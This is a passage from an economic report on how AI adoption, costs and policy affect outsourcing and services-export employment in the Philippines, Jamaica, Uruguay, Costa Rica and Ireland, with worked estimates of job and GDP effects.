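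AI could still be a cause, because it can reduce sales too. Sellers reports that IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, attributed the revision to AI adoption, changes in what buyers want and stronger foreign competition. Punongbayan's argument also fits the best case better than the slower scenario, in which jobs decline after growing by 70,000 in 2025.

Job growth had already slowed before the revision. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that employment rose by 8.2% in 2023, more than twice the 2025 rate. Forecasts for 2026 range from 2.6% to 3.7%. As in India, the end of the pandemic boom may explain part of the slowdown.

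### What AI does to a support agent's work

Bjurman Bergman and Wang conclude that the Philippines faces a higher risk of AI-driven displacement than its income level would suggest. More than 40% of its workers do routine tasks, and Filipinos were early users of AI. In March 2024 they visited ChatGPT 1.67 times per internet user, nearly four times the world average. However, the 40% includes routine manual work, which language models cannot do, and heavy use of ChatGPT could equally help workers adapt.

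Two thirds of digital services exporters in the Philippines reported that they were adopting AI, but only a quarter had seen any change in their job structure. Contact centres were using AI to train agents faster and reduce staff turnover.

Most of the agents in the customer support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the source of the 15% productivity gain mentioned earlier, worked in the Philippines. The study covered 5,172 agents who gave technical help by text chat to small American businesses for a company that sells business software. Starting in late 2020, the company gave some of them an AI assistant that followed the conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents received the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in their work with those among agents who did not yet have it.

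The 15% is the average gain in issues resolved per hour. The newest and least skilled agents gained about 30%, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The developers had trained the assistant partly on top performers' chats, so it seems to have passed those agents' methods on to beginners. It also improved agents' English, particularly outside the United States.

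An AI assistant can make new contact-centre recruits useful sooner, which helps the Philippine industry because it constantly trains new people. But the same assistant would also help recruits in countries with less experience, which supports Baldwin's expectation that the Philippines will lose part of the advantage it gets from English.

The study measured output per hour, not employment. If all 1.68 million contact-centre workers became 15% more productive and the volume of work did not change, the industry would need about 220,000 fewer people. The industry added 60,000 workers in 2025, so demand grew substantially, most firms are still far from a 15% gain, or both. The study also covers only one company's text chats and an early language model that could only make suggestions, whereas an AI agent that resolves an issue alone saves all the time a worker would have spent on it.

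Low prices still protect many of these jobs. Contact centres earn about $20,000 a year per worker, or roughly $10 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. An agent who resolves four issues an hour therefore costs the client about $2.50 per issue. Gartner, a research firm, predicts that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved issue by 2030, which Sellers cites as a reason for companies to keep their offshore agents. But this is a forecast for a young market, and if AI costs less than predicted, the most that human agents could charge would fall.

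### Why a growing total can hide an effect

The growth in jobs shows that AI has not caused a collapse, but employment might have grown faster without it. Cavell, an analyst firm, expects the number of human contact-centre agents worldwide to rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, and estimates that automation will keep about 1.9 million more jobs from being created over that period. If both forecasts are right, AI will prevent more than half of the growth that would otherwise have occurred.

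An industry can also grow while each client buys less. Suppose a supplier in Manila has five contracts, each worth $20 million a year and employing 1,000 agents. AI then takes over a fifth of the calls, and every client renews for 800 agents and $16 million. If the supplier wins two more contracts on the same terms, it will have 5,600 agents and $112 million in revenue, both up 12%. Such growth lasts only while suppliers can win contracts from companies that still do the work themselves, or take them from other exporters such as Jamaica, whose outsourcing industry has lost about a third of its jobs.

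The number of agents or calls in each contract at renewal would show whether this is happening. The available evidence weakly suggests that it is not. In a survey about 2025 by the Philippine contact-centre association, executives ranked the expansion of existing accounts as the main source of growth, ahead of new clients. The ranking does not show how much any account grew, and executives may have meant growth in revenue rather than in the amount of work.

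Data on prices per call would also help measure productivity. Revenue per contact-centre worker rose by about 3% in 2025. If it had stayed at its 2024 level, the industry would have needed about 50,000 more workers to earn the same revenue, so rising productivity might have reduced employment by nearly as many jobs as the industry added. But 3% is also close to US inflation, so suppliers may have charged more for the same work. If they instead cut prices, revenue per worker could understate the gain in productivity.

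This is becoming harder to measure because contracts are changing. According to Ammachchi, clients increasingly pay for results instead of hours. A supplier that bills by the hour loses revenue when AI saves time, but one that charges per resolved issue keeps the saving until the client renegotiates. Falling prices may therefore appear only when contracts come up for renewal.

New entrants are likely to feel a slowdown first, as graduates did in India. The increase of 60,000 jobs is a net figure. If 30% of the 1.62 million contact-centre workers left during the year, firms hired about 546,000 people. If firms gave a fifth of those jobs to experienced workers instead of beginners, they would hire about 109,000 fewer beginners with no change in total employment. Punongbayan points to a Stanford study of US payroll data, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations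 lagged behind that of their peers in less exposed ones, mostly because of weaker hiring. The study is descriptive and covers American workers, but the Philippines could collect the same data by age and experience.

Official headcounts may also miss people who have a job but no work. Philippine law lets employers put staff on "floating status", without work or pay, for up to six months. Ammachchi reports that Wipro placed about 400 workers in Cebu on this status in late 2025, and that the American outsourcing company TTEC allegedly did the same to at least 1,500. Former TTEC workers say this happened because Verizon, a US telephone company, had ended its contract. In *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026), John Kyle Enero, a vice president of the outsourcing workers' group BIEN Pilipinas, says the group has documented cases in which plans to introduce AI led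 to floating status.

These accounts come from unions and workers in dispute with their employers, and the reported cases at Wipro and TTEC involve about 0.1% of the industry's workforce. Companies have announced more new jobs than that. Concentrix plans to create 4,000 in Quezon City, and Omega Healthcare has discussed doubling its Philippine staff to 5,000 by the end of 2026. Floating status matters mainly because it can delay signs of job losses. A worker who loses a client's account in June may not appear as unemployed until December.

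### Pressure from Washington

With three quarters of its clients in the United States, the industry is also vulnerable to American laws against offshoring. The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego and the Republican Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025, and a House version followed in August. The bill applies to companies with at least 50 call-centre employees that move 30% or more of a centre's call volume abroad. According to the U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) and the Office of Senator Gallego's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025), it would have these effects:

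- **Notice:** Companies would have to tell the Department of Labor 120 days before moving the work, or pay up to $10,000 for each day of violation.
- **Public list:** The department would list these companies for up to five years, during which they could not receive new federal grants or guaranteed loans. Those with existing awards would pay a monthly penalty of 8.3% of the money received so far.
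- **Federal contracts:** Contractors would have to do all call-centre work for the government in the United States.
- **Disclosure:** Agents would have to give their location at the start of a conversation, and customers could ask for an agent in the United States. Companies would also have to disclose the use of AI and offer a human in the United States on request.

As of June 2026, the last action wtfvote.us listed for the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2025. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

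The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications companies, could act without a new law. On 26 March 2026 it voted to seek comments on new customer service rules for telephone, cable and satellite television companies, which would also cover support for their internet services. *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026) proposes to limit the share of customer calls that these companies handle abroad and asks whether 30% would be appropriate. Foreign agents would need to be proficient in American English. Companies would have to tell customers at the start of a call that the agent is abroad, and customers could ask for a transfer to the United States.

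The FCC is also considering requiring that calls involving sensitive data, such as credit card numbers, be handled in the United States. According to Steptoe's *Press 1 for America*, it may extend some of the rules to companies covered by the US law on telemarketing calls, which would affect far more of the Philippines' clients. The comment period ended in June. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues that the FCC has no authority over how companies run and staff their call centres. The FCC had not adopted a final rule by mid-August, and Punongbayan still described the plans as proposals in November.

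Such rules could also speed up automation. The bill would penalise companies for moving calls abroad, but not for replacing their American call centres with AI. An AI agent running in the United States would probably not count as a foreign call centre under the FCC's limit either, so a telephone company could comply by automating its Philippine calls instead of hiring Americans. The right to speak to a human in the United States would make this less attractive, but only if many customers used it.

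Punongbayan suggests that the mere prospect of restrictions may lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines. This would slow hiring over the same years as AI, so industry totals cannot be used to separate the two causes. Comparing clients could help, because AI is available to all of them, while the American measures affect only those that serve customers in the United States. AI is the likelier explanation if European clients cut their Philippine contracts as much as American ones do, and the proposed rules are likelier if the cuts come mainly from American telephone and cable companies.

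## Jamaica: a third of outsourcing jobs lost, with the cause disputed

Jamaica, an island of 2.8 million people, sells much the same service as the Philippines, mostly answering calls for North American companies. Its outsourcing industry employed 12,500 people in 2012 and at least 60,000 at its peak in 2023–24. It has since lost about a third of those jobs, and Jamaicans disagree about whether AI caused the losses.

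### Counting the jobs

Jamaica's outsourcing industry employed 60,000 to 65,000 people at its peak and about 40,000 in July 2026, according to Wayne Sinclair, the outgoing president of the Global Services Association of Jamaica (GSAJ) (Jamaica Gleaner, *Global services workforce in decline*, 2026). His successor, Yoni Epstein, bases the 40,000 figure on the association's latest industry census (Jamaica Gleaner, *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts*, 2026). Earnings fell 10%, from just over $1 billion in 2024 to about $900 million in 2025.

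Other counts are higher. Delano Seiveright, a junior minister, was still citing more than 50,000 jobs in 2026, according to the Ministry of Industry, Investment and Commerce's *AI to reshape, not replace, Jamaica’s global services sector*. The Jamaica Gleaner's *It’s Time to Change the Narrative and Renew Public-Private Partnership* (2026), which makes the industry's case, also gave a figure of 50,000, one week before Epstein spoke about the census. The census figure is more credible, because the association counted the jobs and a lobby group rarely gains from making its industry look smaller than ministers say. But the association now wants more government help, and a large loss strengthens that request. By late July the government had also adopted the 40,000 figure and put annual earnings at $700–900 million, according to the Office of the Prime Minister's *National Security Council Approves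 Strategic Measures to Strengthen Jamaica’s Economic Security* (2026).

The industry is roughly back to its 2021 size. In May 2021 the government counted 40,000 jobs and aimed for 70,000 by 2025, according to the Ministry of Industry, Investment and Commerce's *Cabinet To Receive Strategy To Expand BPO Industry*.

Most of the lost jobs were at large firms. Gyles (2026), in *As BPO contracts, workers must prepare for change*, notes that the number of companies fell from more than 90 to about 70 in the two years to March 2026. But Sinclair says that 15 to 20 companies employed about three quarters of the workforce at the peak. The others averaged about 200 workers each, so closing 20 of them would have eliminated only about 4,000 jobs. This fits Sinclair's account that the main cause was clients shrinking or ending individual campaigns.

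### What the loss costs the country

Services exports equalled 24% of Jamaica's GDP in 2024, and most came from tourism, according to the IMF's *Request for Purchase Under the Rapid Financing Instrument* (2026). Outsourcing earned about a fifth of services export revenue, or 4.5% of GDP, based on the $22.01 billion GDP figure on the World Bank's *Jamaica* data page.

Epstein estimates that 80% of the industry's earnings stay in the country. That was $720 million in 2025, of which about $504 million went to wages. The true share staying in the country is probably below 80%, because the $720 million includes operating expenses, some of which pay for imported fuel and equipment.

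If clients withdraw a quarter of their 2024 purchases, the first-round loss formula gives 0.045 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.9% of GDP, using Epstein's 80%. That is less than the estimates for India and the Philippines because outsourcing is a smaller part of Jamaica's economy.

The measured 10% fall in earnings cost about 0.4% of GDP, but the 2025 figure includes months when many of the lost jobs still existed. Each worker brought in about $16,700 in 2024. If that has not changed, the remaining 40,000 workers will bring in about $670 million a year, and the loss will be 1.2% of GDP.

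The outsourcing loss coincided with a much larger loss of tourism income. Hurricane Melissa struck on 28 October 2025, and the IMF expected it to cut net income from travel by about $1 billion in that financial year. The IMF also expected money sent home by Jamaicans abroad to rise by about $290 million, which would nearly replace the foreign currency lost from outsourcing but would not also cover the lost tourism income.

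### Who blames what

Epstein blames low productivity, the hurricane and low unemployment, which makes recruiting hard. He says AI "isn't one of" the causes. He also told Sharma (2026), in *QA*, that seasonal e-commerce work had gone to cheaper countries. The Jamaican dollar has also lost value more slowly since 2022 than in the decade before, so local wages cost foreign clients more. Sinclair also blames the hurricane, the labour shortage and costs, and says large global companies moved work to countries with better incentives and more marketing.

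Both men have a stake in this account. Epstein founded and runs itel, an outsourcing company with 3,500 staff, and has developed more than 500,000 square feet of contact-centre space, according to ICT Pulse, a Caribbean technology podcast. Clients, lenders and tenants would be more wary of an industry that AI is replacing than of one with high costs. If the causes are skills and marketing, the GSAJ can ask the government to pay for training and promotion. But Epstein deals with clients directly, so he can see better than most why they leave.

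The government also blames lottery scamming, in which callers persuade people to pay a fee for a prize that doesn't exist. In July 2026 the National Security Council, chaired by Prime Minister Andrew Holness, concluded that scamming had raised the industry's costs and damaged Jamaica's reputation. This explanation is convenient for the government, which can promise tougher laws more easily than it can change what American companies buy.

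The business columnist Yaneek Page makes the main case for AI as a cause. Page (2026), in *BPO Transition*, accepts that some contracts went to human agents in Guatemala, Colombia or the Philippines, but argues that AI has shrunk or reshaped the customer-support budgets that Jamaica competes for. Page also suggests that the industry's leaders deny AI's role to maintain investors' and clients' confidence. Page had warned of such a shock in May 2024, and so has a stake in this explanation. The column's evidence is indirect and includes two figures that are not specific to Jamaica. One is a Gartner projection that AI would cut contact-centre labour costs worldwide by $80 billion by 2026. The other comes from a survey by Salesforce, which sells AI agents, in which the share of customer service organisations using them rose from 39% to 66% in a year.

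### Testing the explanations

The decline began well before the hurricane. In October 2024, Andre Haughton, an economist and opposition spokesman, listed the closure of several centres run by the outsourcing company ibex and the transfer of the telephone company Flow's customer calls to Guyana (Jamaica Observer, *The future of Montego Bay’s BPO industry*, 2024).

According to *Jamaica Call Center Sector Sheds US$220M, 5,000 Jobs* (Williams, 2026), the industry lost about 5,000 jobs in the financial year to March 2026. Even if the hurricane caused all of those losses, it would explain only a quarter of the 20,000. Page gives a fall from about 62,000 to under 50,000 over two years, so if the two estimates are comparable, most of the fall came before the storm. The storm may still have done lasting damage, because it hit when companies were hiring for Thanksgiving and Christmas, and some clients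 moved work abroad that may not come back. However, according to the article making the industry's case, the sector maintained employment through the hurricane, which is hard to reconcile with blaming the storm for a large share of the losses.

The labour shortage also began before the decline. Operators were complaining of one around the end of 2021, according to Our Today's *Growing shortage of BPO workers for hire in Jamaica*. The industry then added about 20,000 jobs while unemployment fell from 8.4% in 2021 to 4.4% in 2023. Unemployment hardly changed in 2024, as the industry began to shrink. A shortage can raise wages and leave posts empty, but it doesn't easily explain why clients cancelled campaigns that already had staff.

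Costs are a better explanation, though the IMF's index of Jamaica's exchange rate, adjusted for inflation there and in its trading partners, rose by only about 3% in the two years to March 2025. That seems too little to drive away a third of the work. But the index does not compare Jamaica with rivals such as Guatemala or Egypt, and call-centre wages may have risen faster than prices.

There is less evidence on crime as a cause of the job losses. Edwards (March 2025), in *After US shows ticket scam, can Jamaican BPOs be trusted?*, discussed allegations that an employee at a Jamaican outsourcing centre took part in a fraud involving 900 concert tickets. A case like that gives clients a reason to leave, but no published figure shows how many left because of it.

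The growth of the Philippine industry is the best evidence that AI alone did not cause Jamaica's job losses. Philippine contact centres added about 60,000 workers in 2025, even though they also serve mostly American clients, who can buy the same AI. Jamaica must therefore have had some disadvantage of its own.

But AI and high costs can both contribute to the same job losses. Suppose an American retailer pays for 500 agents in Kingston and 500 in Manila, and AI starts handling a fifth of the calls, so the retailer needs only 800 agents. If calls cost less to handle in Manila, it may keep all 500 agents there and cut Kingston to 300, a 40% loss. The manager in Kingston could truthfully say that the client had chosen a cheaper country, although the client would not have cut any jobs without AI.

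Jamaica's loss of competitiveness is therefore the best-supported reason why the cuts happened there rather than elsewhere, and AI may be one reason why clients cut jobs at all. Nobody has published the data needed to estimate AI's share of the losses. Page wants the industry and the government to measure each cause. The most useful data would be the number of agents each client employed in every country before and after it cut its Jamaican campaign, with voice calls counted separately from chat, email and data processing.

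| Main cause | Client's agents in all countries | Pattern in Jamaica |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Fall | Simple, repetitive contacts go first, probably in chat before voice |
| Costs, productivity or crime | Stay about the same | Voice and non-voice work both leave |
| Hurricane | Stay about the same | Losses mainly in the west, after October 2025 |
| Labour shortage | Stay about the same | Unfilled posts and rising wages |

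The GSAJ could use its existing census to ask members whether the work from each lost campaign went to people in another country, to software or to the client's own staff.

### What happened to the workers

Unemployment hardly changed. It was 3.5% in October 2024 and 3.3% in October 2025, just before the hurricane, according to the Ministry of Finance and the Public Service's *Fiscal Policy Paper FY 2026/27* (2026). It was 3.7% in January 2025 and 3.6% in January 2026, according to NCB Capital Markets' *PIOJ Estimates Jamaica Economy Contracted 5.9% in Jan–Mar 2026*. Jamaica's labour force is roughly 1.4 million, so 20,000 more unemployed people would have raised the rate by about 1.4 percentage points. Some of the 20,000 may have lost their jobs after January, but most of those who lost theirs earlier must have found other work, stopped looking or emigrated.

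The unemployment rate also doesn't show what the new jobs pay. If the industry averaged about 50,000 workers in 2025, its wage bill comes to about $10,000 per worker. If 20,000 former workers had all found jobs that paid 30% less, their combined earnings would be $60 million a year lower, or about 0.3% of GDP.

Women held 71% of outsourcing jobs in 2024, so they have probably borne most of the losses. Many workers joined the industry straight from school. Gyles points out that a 30-year-old call-centre worker needs time and money to retrain for data analytics or finance, and has little of either after a layoff. Page wants the government to publish how many workers lost their jobs, how many retrained, and what they earn a year later.

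### What the government has done

The government's National AI Task Force issued policy recommendations in early 2025. Measures for outsourcing have mostly concerned skills and promotion. The Global Services Skills Council, which the GSAJ and public agencies set up in 2019, trained about 2,000 people in its first phase, mainly as supervisors and managers. Its next phase will focus more on AI. The Inter-American Development Bank is also funding a five-year training project for the sector.

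After the hurricane, the government promised to spend more on promoting the industry. It is also revising the rules for special economic zones, drafting a work-from-home policy and preparing tougher laws against scamming. The GSAJ and three public bodies have formed a task force on the industry's recovery.

The Cabinet has recently approved a new strategy to move the industry from answering calls to "knowledge process outsourcing", such as financial analysis, research and legal support. According to Page, the aim is to raise the share of this work from 20% to 40%. If that share refers to jobs, 16,000 of today's 40,000 workers would have to do this work. In Haughton's 2024 figures, only 1.5% of jobs, or about 900, were in this category, so the 20% starting point is uncertain. The 2021 strategy had also promised training for higher-value work.

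Page supports the change but warns that knowledge work employs fewer people and that generative AI can already do its entry-level tasks, such as document review and routine reports. Industry leaders still expect earnings to return to $1 billion a year if firms adopt AI and offer higher-value services (Hines, 2026, *BPO leaders bullish despite decline in employment numbers*). With 40,000 workers, that would require about $25,000 per worker, 50% more than in 2024. The industry could therefore recover its earnings without restoring any of the 20,000 lost jobs.

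## Uruguay and Costa Rica: software and shared services

Jamaica's government wants its outsourcing firms to move from answering calls to more skilled work, and Uruguay and Costa Rica already sell a good deal of it. Uruguay, with about 3.5 million people, mainly exports software. Costa Rica, with about five million, hosts many shared service centres, where multinationals handle accounting, payroll, purchasing and customer support for their branches in other countries. According to *Informe TIC* (August 2026), a report by Uruguay's investment agency, Uruguay XXI, the two countries lead Latin America in software exports per person, with $429 in Costa Rica and $345 in Uruguay in 2024, compared with $58 in Argentina.

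### What Uruguay sells

Members of CUTI, Uruguay's IT trade association, had sales of $3.68 billion in 2024, or 4.5% of GDP. They made $2.32 billion of those sales abroad, 7% more than in 2023. Foreign subsidiaries made about 8% of the sales abroad, which leaves $2.13 billion of exports from Uruguay itself, or 2.6% of GDP. The central bank, which follows the rules for trade statistics, counts only $1.32 billion of computer services exports, or 1.6% of GDP. The United States bought 77.6% of the industry's exports, the United Kingdom 9.8% and Chile 4.0%.

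Estimates of employment vary just as much. The labour ministry's records show 34,411 IT workers in 2025, the household survey shows 24,279, and CUTI's members employed 20,464 in 2024. Half of the workers in the ministry's records are in micro-enterprises that average 1.5 people each. Uruguay XXI suggests that some of these are really contractors, who don't appear in any layoff figure when they lose a client.

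If 80% of IT export earnings stay in Uruguay, losing a quarter of those exports would cost the country 0.3–0.5% of GDP. The wider "global services" sector, which includes call centres and back offices as well as software, contributes about 5% of GDP and employs more than 34,000 people, according to Nearshore Americas' *Uruguay's Global Services Hiring Stalls as Costs Rise, Automation Bites*. If the 5% measures domestic value added, losing a quarter of it would cost about 1.25% of GDP.

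Uruguay exempts exports of software and related services from corporate income tax, so higher profits from AI would not make up for lost taxes on wages.

### Which jobs exporters are filling

The consultancy Advice tracks hiring by global services companies in Uruguay. Their vacancies rose sixfold between 2020 and 2022, to about 3,000, then fell by 17.7% in 2023. They have since averaged about 2,550 a year, even though hiring in the rest of the economy grew in 2024 and 2025. The changes in 2025 differed widely between types of work:

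| Type of work | Change in hiring, 2025 | Do higher costs fit? | Does AI fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call centres | −27.1% | Yes, clients can easily move the work | Yes |
| Interface design | −25% | Partly | Yes |
| Software testing | −13.3% | Partly | Yes |
| Technical support | Up | No | Not if AI replaces workers |
| Payroll and recruitment | Up | No | Not if AI replaces workers |
| Data science and AI | +70.1% | No | Yes |

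Advice mainly blames costs. For example, a developer who earns 120,000 pesos a month costs an American client $2,500 if a dollar buys 48 pesos, but $3,000 if it buys only 40. Uruguayan wages have risen significantly in dollar terms since 2022. In January 2026 the central bank's index of competitiveness with countries outside the region reached its lowest level since the series began in 2000.

Costs explain well why total hiring stopped growing, but a strong peso makes every type of worker more expensive, so it doesn't explain why firms hired fewer designers and more payroll staff. AI can explain the fall in design and testing, and it probably contributed to the fall in call-centre hiring. But if AI were simply replacing people in exposed jobs, hiring should also have fallen in payroll, which follows fixed rules, and in technical support, where AI raised output in the study by Brynjolfsson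 and colleagues.

The pattern therefore fits a combination of costs and AI, though the numbers are small. If 2,550 vacancies are spread over a dozen types of work, a 25% fall in one type is about 50 vacancies, and a single company could cause that. Hiring data for the same roles in India would help separate the two causes, because the rupee has weakened. If Indian exporters have also cut back on interface designers, the peso is probably not the main reason.

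The shift towards AI specialists began earlier. La Mañana reported that demand for them grew by 260% in 2024, while demand for software architects, interface designers and testers fell. IT job adverts across the whole economy fell by 19% to 13,240 in the year to October 2024, while the number of people completing IT courses rose by 39% to 1,779. Uruguay XXI still lists a shortage of senior staff among the reasons for the industry's slower growth. As in India, beginners seem to be struggling more than experienced workers.

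### The IMF's estimate of the gains

*Boosting Growth in Uruguay Through Structural Reforms and Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF staff paper (Castellanos, Evans and colleagues, 2025), estimates that AI could raise Uruguay's output by 8.5–9% over about 30 years, or roughly 0.3% a year, and by up to 10% under more favourable assumptions.

One study applied Felten's exposure index and the IMF's complementarity measure to Uruguay's 2023 household survey. Uruguay's workers are about as exposed as those in the average emerging economy, and less exposed than those in Chile or Mexico. Between the ages of 20 and 40, many move from exposed jobs where AI is more likely to replace them to exposed jobs where it is more likely to help them. The youngest workers are therefore at the greatest risk of being replaced, and AI may also take over the tasks they would have learned from.

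The second step is a model in which capital, including AI, takes over some of the tasks that workers do. In simplified form, the total wages of a group of workers are

**wages = (1 − α) × η × national output**

where α is the share of the group's work that capital does and η is the importance of that work in the economy. Suppose α rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and national output grows by 9%. The group's wages then fall by about 7%. If AI also makes the remaining work more valuable, so that η rises by 10%, they rise by about 3% instead.

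The paper has no direct estimate of how far α will rise. It assumes that capital's share of national income will increase as much between 2014 and 2048 as it did between 1980 and 2014, and that the most exposed groups will see the largest increases. Because it assumes a productivity gain of only 1.5%, a figure from the economist Daron Acemoglu, most of the extra output must come from investment in capital. The baseline keeps η fixed. Other versions raise it for groups that AI is likely to help, either at the expense of other groups or with a further productivity gain for everyone.

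In most versions, wage inequality falls because many exposed workers are high earners. Wealth inequality rises because the returns go to people who own capital. In the baseline, people at every income level are better off than they would be without AI, since high earners who lose wages gain income from their investments.

This is weak evidence about exporters. Workers in the model take pay cuts but never lose their jobs or change occupation. The model also leaves out trade links, so it can't account for American clients cancelling contracts with firms in Montevideo. If foreign companies own the AI that replaces Uruguayan workers, much of the new capital income will go abroad, as in Levy Yeyati's model. The 8.5–9% is better read as an estimate for the domestic economy, excluding any gain or loss from exports.

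### What the trade unions fear

In *La Inteligencia Artificial y el Mundo del Trabajo* (2025), the unions' research institute, Instituto Cuesta Duarte, applies the ILO's regional estimates to Uruguay. On those estimates, generative AI could affect 26–38% of jobs but fully automate only 2–5%. The institute expects the first visible effects within one or two years, in back offices and customer service, and later ones in finance, purchasing, human resources and the professions.

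Its three main concerns are:

- **Polarisation:** Workers with good internet connections and digital skills could gain while others fall behind.
- **Silent automation:** Employers could speed up a job or add the task of supervising AI without changing the worker's pay or job description.
- **Algorithmic monitoring:** Software that measures performance could put unfair pressure on workers.

In customer service, the institute considers more intense work and closer monitoring a greater risk than mass unemployment.

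It proposes that unions negotiate more than 90 days' notice before an employer introduces AI, 80–120 hours of retraining a year, a share of any productivity gains and a 12-month halt to AI-related layoffs. These terms could work well in a Uruguayan bank, but an exporter's foreign client is not bound by them and can end its contract whenever the contract allows. An exporter that must keep its staff for a year after losing a client also has higher costs than a competitor in a country without such rules.

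### Costa Rica's service centres

Costa Rica earned more than $16 billion from services exports, including tourism, in 2024, or 17% of GDP, according to Nearshore Americas' *Costa Rica, Colombia Outshine Brazil, Mexico*. CINDE, which helps multinationals set up in the country, puts exports of higher-value services at $10.5 billion in 2025, roughly 11% of 2024 GDP, in *AI redefines the skills demanded by multinationals with global services operations* (2026). Costa Rica's share of Latin America's exports of modern services, such as computing and business services, rose from 3% to 10% over the period studied by ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region, and the country now ties with Argentina for third place, behind Brazil and Mexico.

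Service companies in Costa Rica's free trade zones employ about 109,000 people, roughly one worker in 20. If 60–80% of export earnings stay in the country, as assumed above for the Philippines, losing a quarter of higher-value services exports would cost Costa Rica 1.7–2.2% of GDP, more than the estimates for India, the Philippines or Jamaica. The share of earnings that stays in the country may be lower, because foreign companies own many of the service centres.

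The World Bank estimated in April 2025 that generative AI could affect 38% of Costa Rican jobs, the highest share in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to Centroamérica360. But most of the exposed jobs in Central America are in a group the bank calls "the great unknown", because it can't tell whether AI will replace the workers or help them. *Inteligencia artificial pone bajo presión hasta 180 mil empleos en Costa Rica* (Umana Rojas, 2026) reports an analysis that found up to 180,000 jobs under pressure. That is more than all the service companies in the free zones employ, which means many of these workers must serve Costa Rican customers.

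Amazon had close to 15,000 staff in Costa Rica in January 2026 (The Tico Times, *Costa Rica Faces Job Losses as Amazon Slashes Thousands in Global Overhaul*, 2026). It dismissed staff there that month and again in May, when the cuts reached finance, call centres and human resources, but it has not said how many people lost their jobs. The government also lowered the minimum workforce Amazon needs to keep its free-zone status from 16,450 to 8,225 (The Tico Times, *Amazon Carries Out New Round of Layoffs in Costa Rica*, 2026). Amazon was already below the old minimum, so the change may partly have legalised a shortfall, but it also lets the company cut up to 6,800 more jobs, about 6% of the free zones' service employment.

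Reports link Amazon's cuts to a flatter management structure, over-hiring during the pandemic and heavier spending on AI. A company that dismisses staff to pay for data centres is cutting jobs because of AI even if no AI system takes over their work.

Other companies cite costs. The American outsourcing company TTEC lowered the number of jobs it had committed to provide in Costa Rica because of high operating costs and competition from India and the Philippines, according to El Financiero's *Empresa de servicios en Zona Franca reduce su compromiso de empleo*. Over three years, at least nine companies have closed plants, cut staff or moved work abroad, eliminating more than 6,000 jobs, according to Ramírez's *Más de 6.000 empleos se han perdido por cierres y reorganizaciones empresariales* (2026). These companies come from several industries, so the total overstates the losses in services.

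Announced expansions are smaller but involve more specialised work. Feuji opened a centre in Heredia in May 2026 and plans up to 150 jobs in AI, software and cybersecurity, according to Procomer's *Technology company Feuji expands in Costa Rica* (2026). More than 1,400 people at the manufacturer 3M's centre run over 150 processes and increasingly use AI, according to CINDE's *3M Global Service Center Marks 10 Years in Costa Rica*. CINDE expects service centres to need more analysts and supervisors and fewer people for routine transactions, but it promotes the industry and has published no forecast of total jobs.

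A shared service centre commonly charges its parent company its costs plus a small margin. If AI halves the centre's payroll, the charge falls too, and Costa Rica loses export revenue even though the centre does as much work as before. An outside supplier with a fixed price, by contrast, can keep the savings from AI until its client renegotiates.

### How software differs from call handling

Demand for software has more room to grow than demand for customer support. A telephone company receives roughly as many calls as its customers have problems, so cheaper support doesn't lead to many more calls. Most companies have a list of software they would like but can't afford. If AI cuts the price of a project from $100,000 to $60,000, a client with a fixed budget of $300,000 can order five projects instead of three, and the exporter's revenue stays the same.

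Developers are also more expensive, which gives clients more reason to automate their work. Uruguay's IT industry earns about $93,000 per worker, even counting all 34,411 workers in the labour ministry's records and excluding the state telecoms company's data services. Philippine outsourcing earns $21,300 per worker. An AI system that produced the same output for $30,000 a year would be too expensive to replace the Philippine worker but would save the client $63,000 on the Uruguayan one. Software is also easier to check, because developers can test it automatically before a customer sees it.

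A software firm, though, can own a product such as a payment system and license the same code to a hundred clients, whereas a call centre has to handle each call separately. AI also lowers the cost of improving that product. Uruguay does relatively little of this so far, with services such as custom development and consulting making up about 80% of its IT sales abroad. In 2024, foreign sales of industry-specific software grew strongly to $386 million, but those of general business software fell from $192 million to $58 million.

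Software workers who lose their jobs usually have more options. In Uruguay, 32% of IT workers have a university degree, compared with 10% of other workers, and many can work remotely for employers abroad. Some may emigrate, and Uruguay would then lose the taxes they pay as well as the exports they produced.

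## Ireland: multinational technology firms, young workers and tax revenue

Ireland has about as many people as Costa Rica but sells many times more services abroad, mostly through Irish subsidiaries of American technology companies. Irish officials and researchers have studied in unusual detail how AI could affect their country.

### Large exports, less income

Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta run much of their European business from Dublin. When a German firm buys advertising or cloud software from one of them, it often pays the Irish subsidiary, and statisticians count the payment as an Irish export. Computer services therefore make up more than half of Ireland's services exports, and total services exports equal well over half of GDP.

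Much less of this money stays in the country than in the call-centre example. Suppose a German company pays €100 to the Irish subsidiary of an American software firm. The subsidiary spends €10 on Irish staff and suppliers, pays its parent €40 for services and makes a profit of €50, on which it pays 15% tax. Irish GDP rises by €60, the €100 export minus the €40 import, but Ireland keeps only €17.50, which is the €10 spent on staff and suppliers plus €7.50 in tax.

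Irish statisticians also publish modified gross national income (GNI*), which removes most of this distortion. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report June 2025* (2025) treats it as the broadest measure of the domestic economy. GNI* was about €320 billion in 2024, less than 60% of GDP.

GDP can also move in the opposite direction from the domestic economy. It fell by 13% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to AJ Bell's *Irish first-quarter economic slide less harsh than estimated* (2026). Modified domestic demand, which measures domestic spending excluding the multinationals' largest accounting transactions, rose by 0.3% in that quarter. Bank of Ireland's *Ireland Outlook July 2026* (2026) attributes the fall in GDP to a few multinationals that had sped up production before expected American tariffs and then cut back. The bank, a commercial lender, forecasts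 that GDP will fall by 3% in 2026 while modified domestic demand grows by 3.5%.

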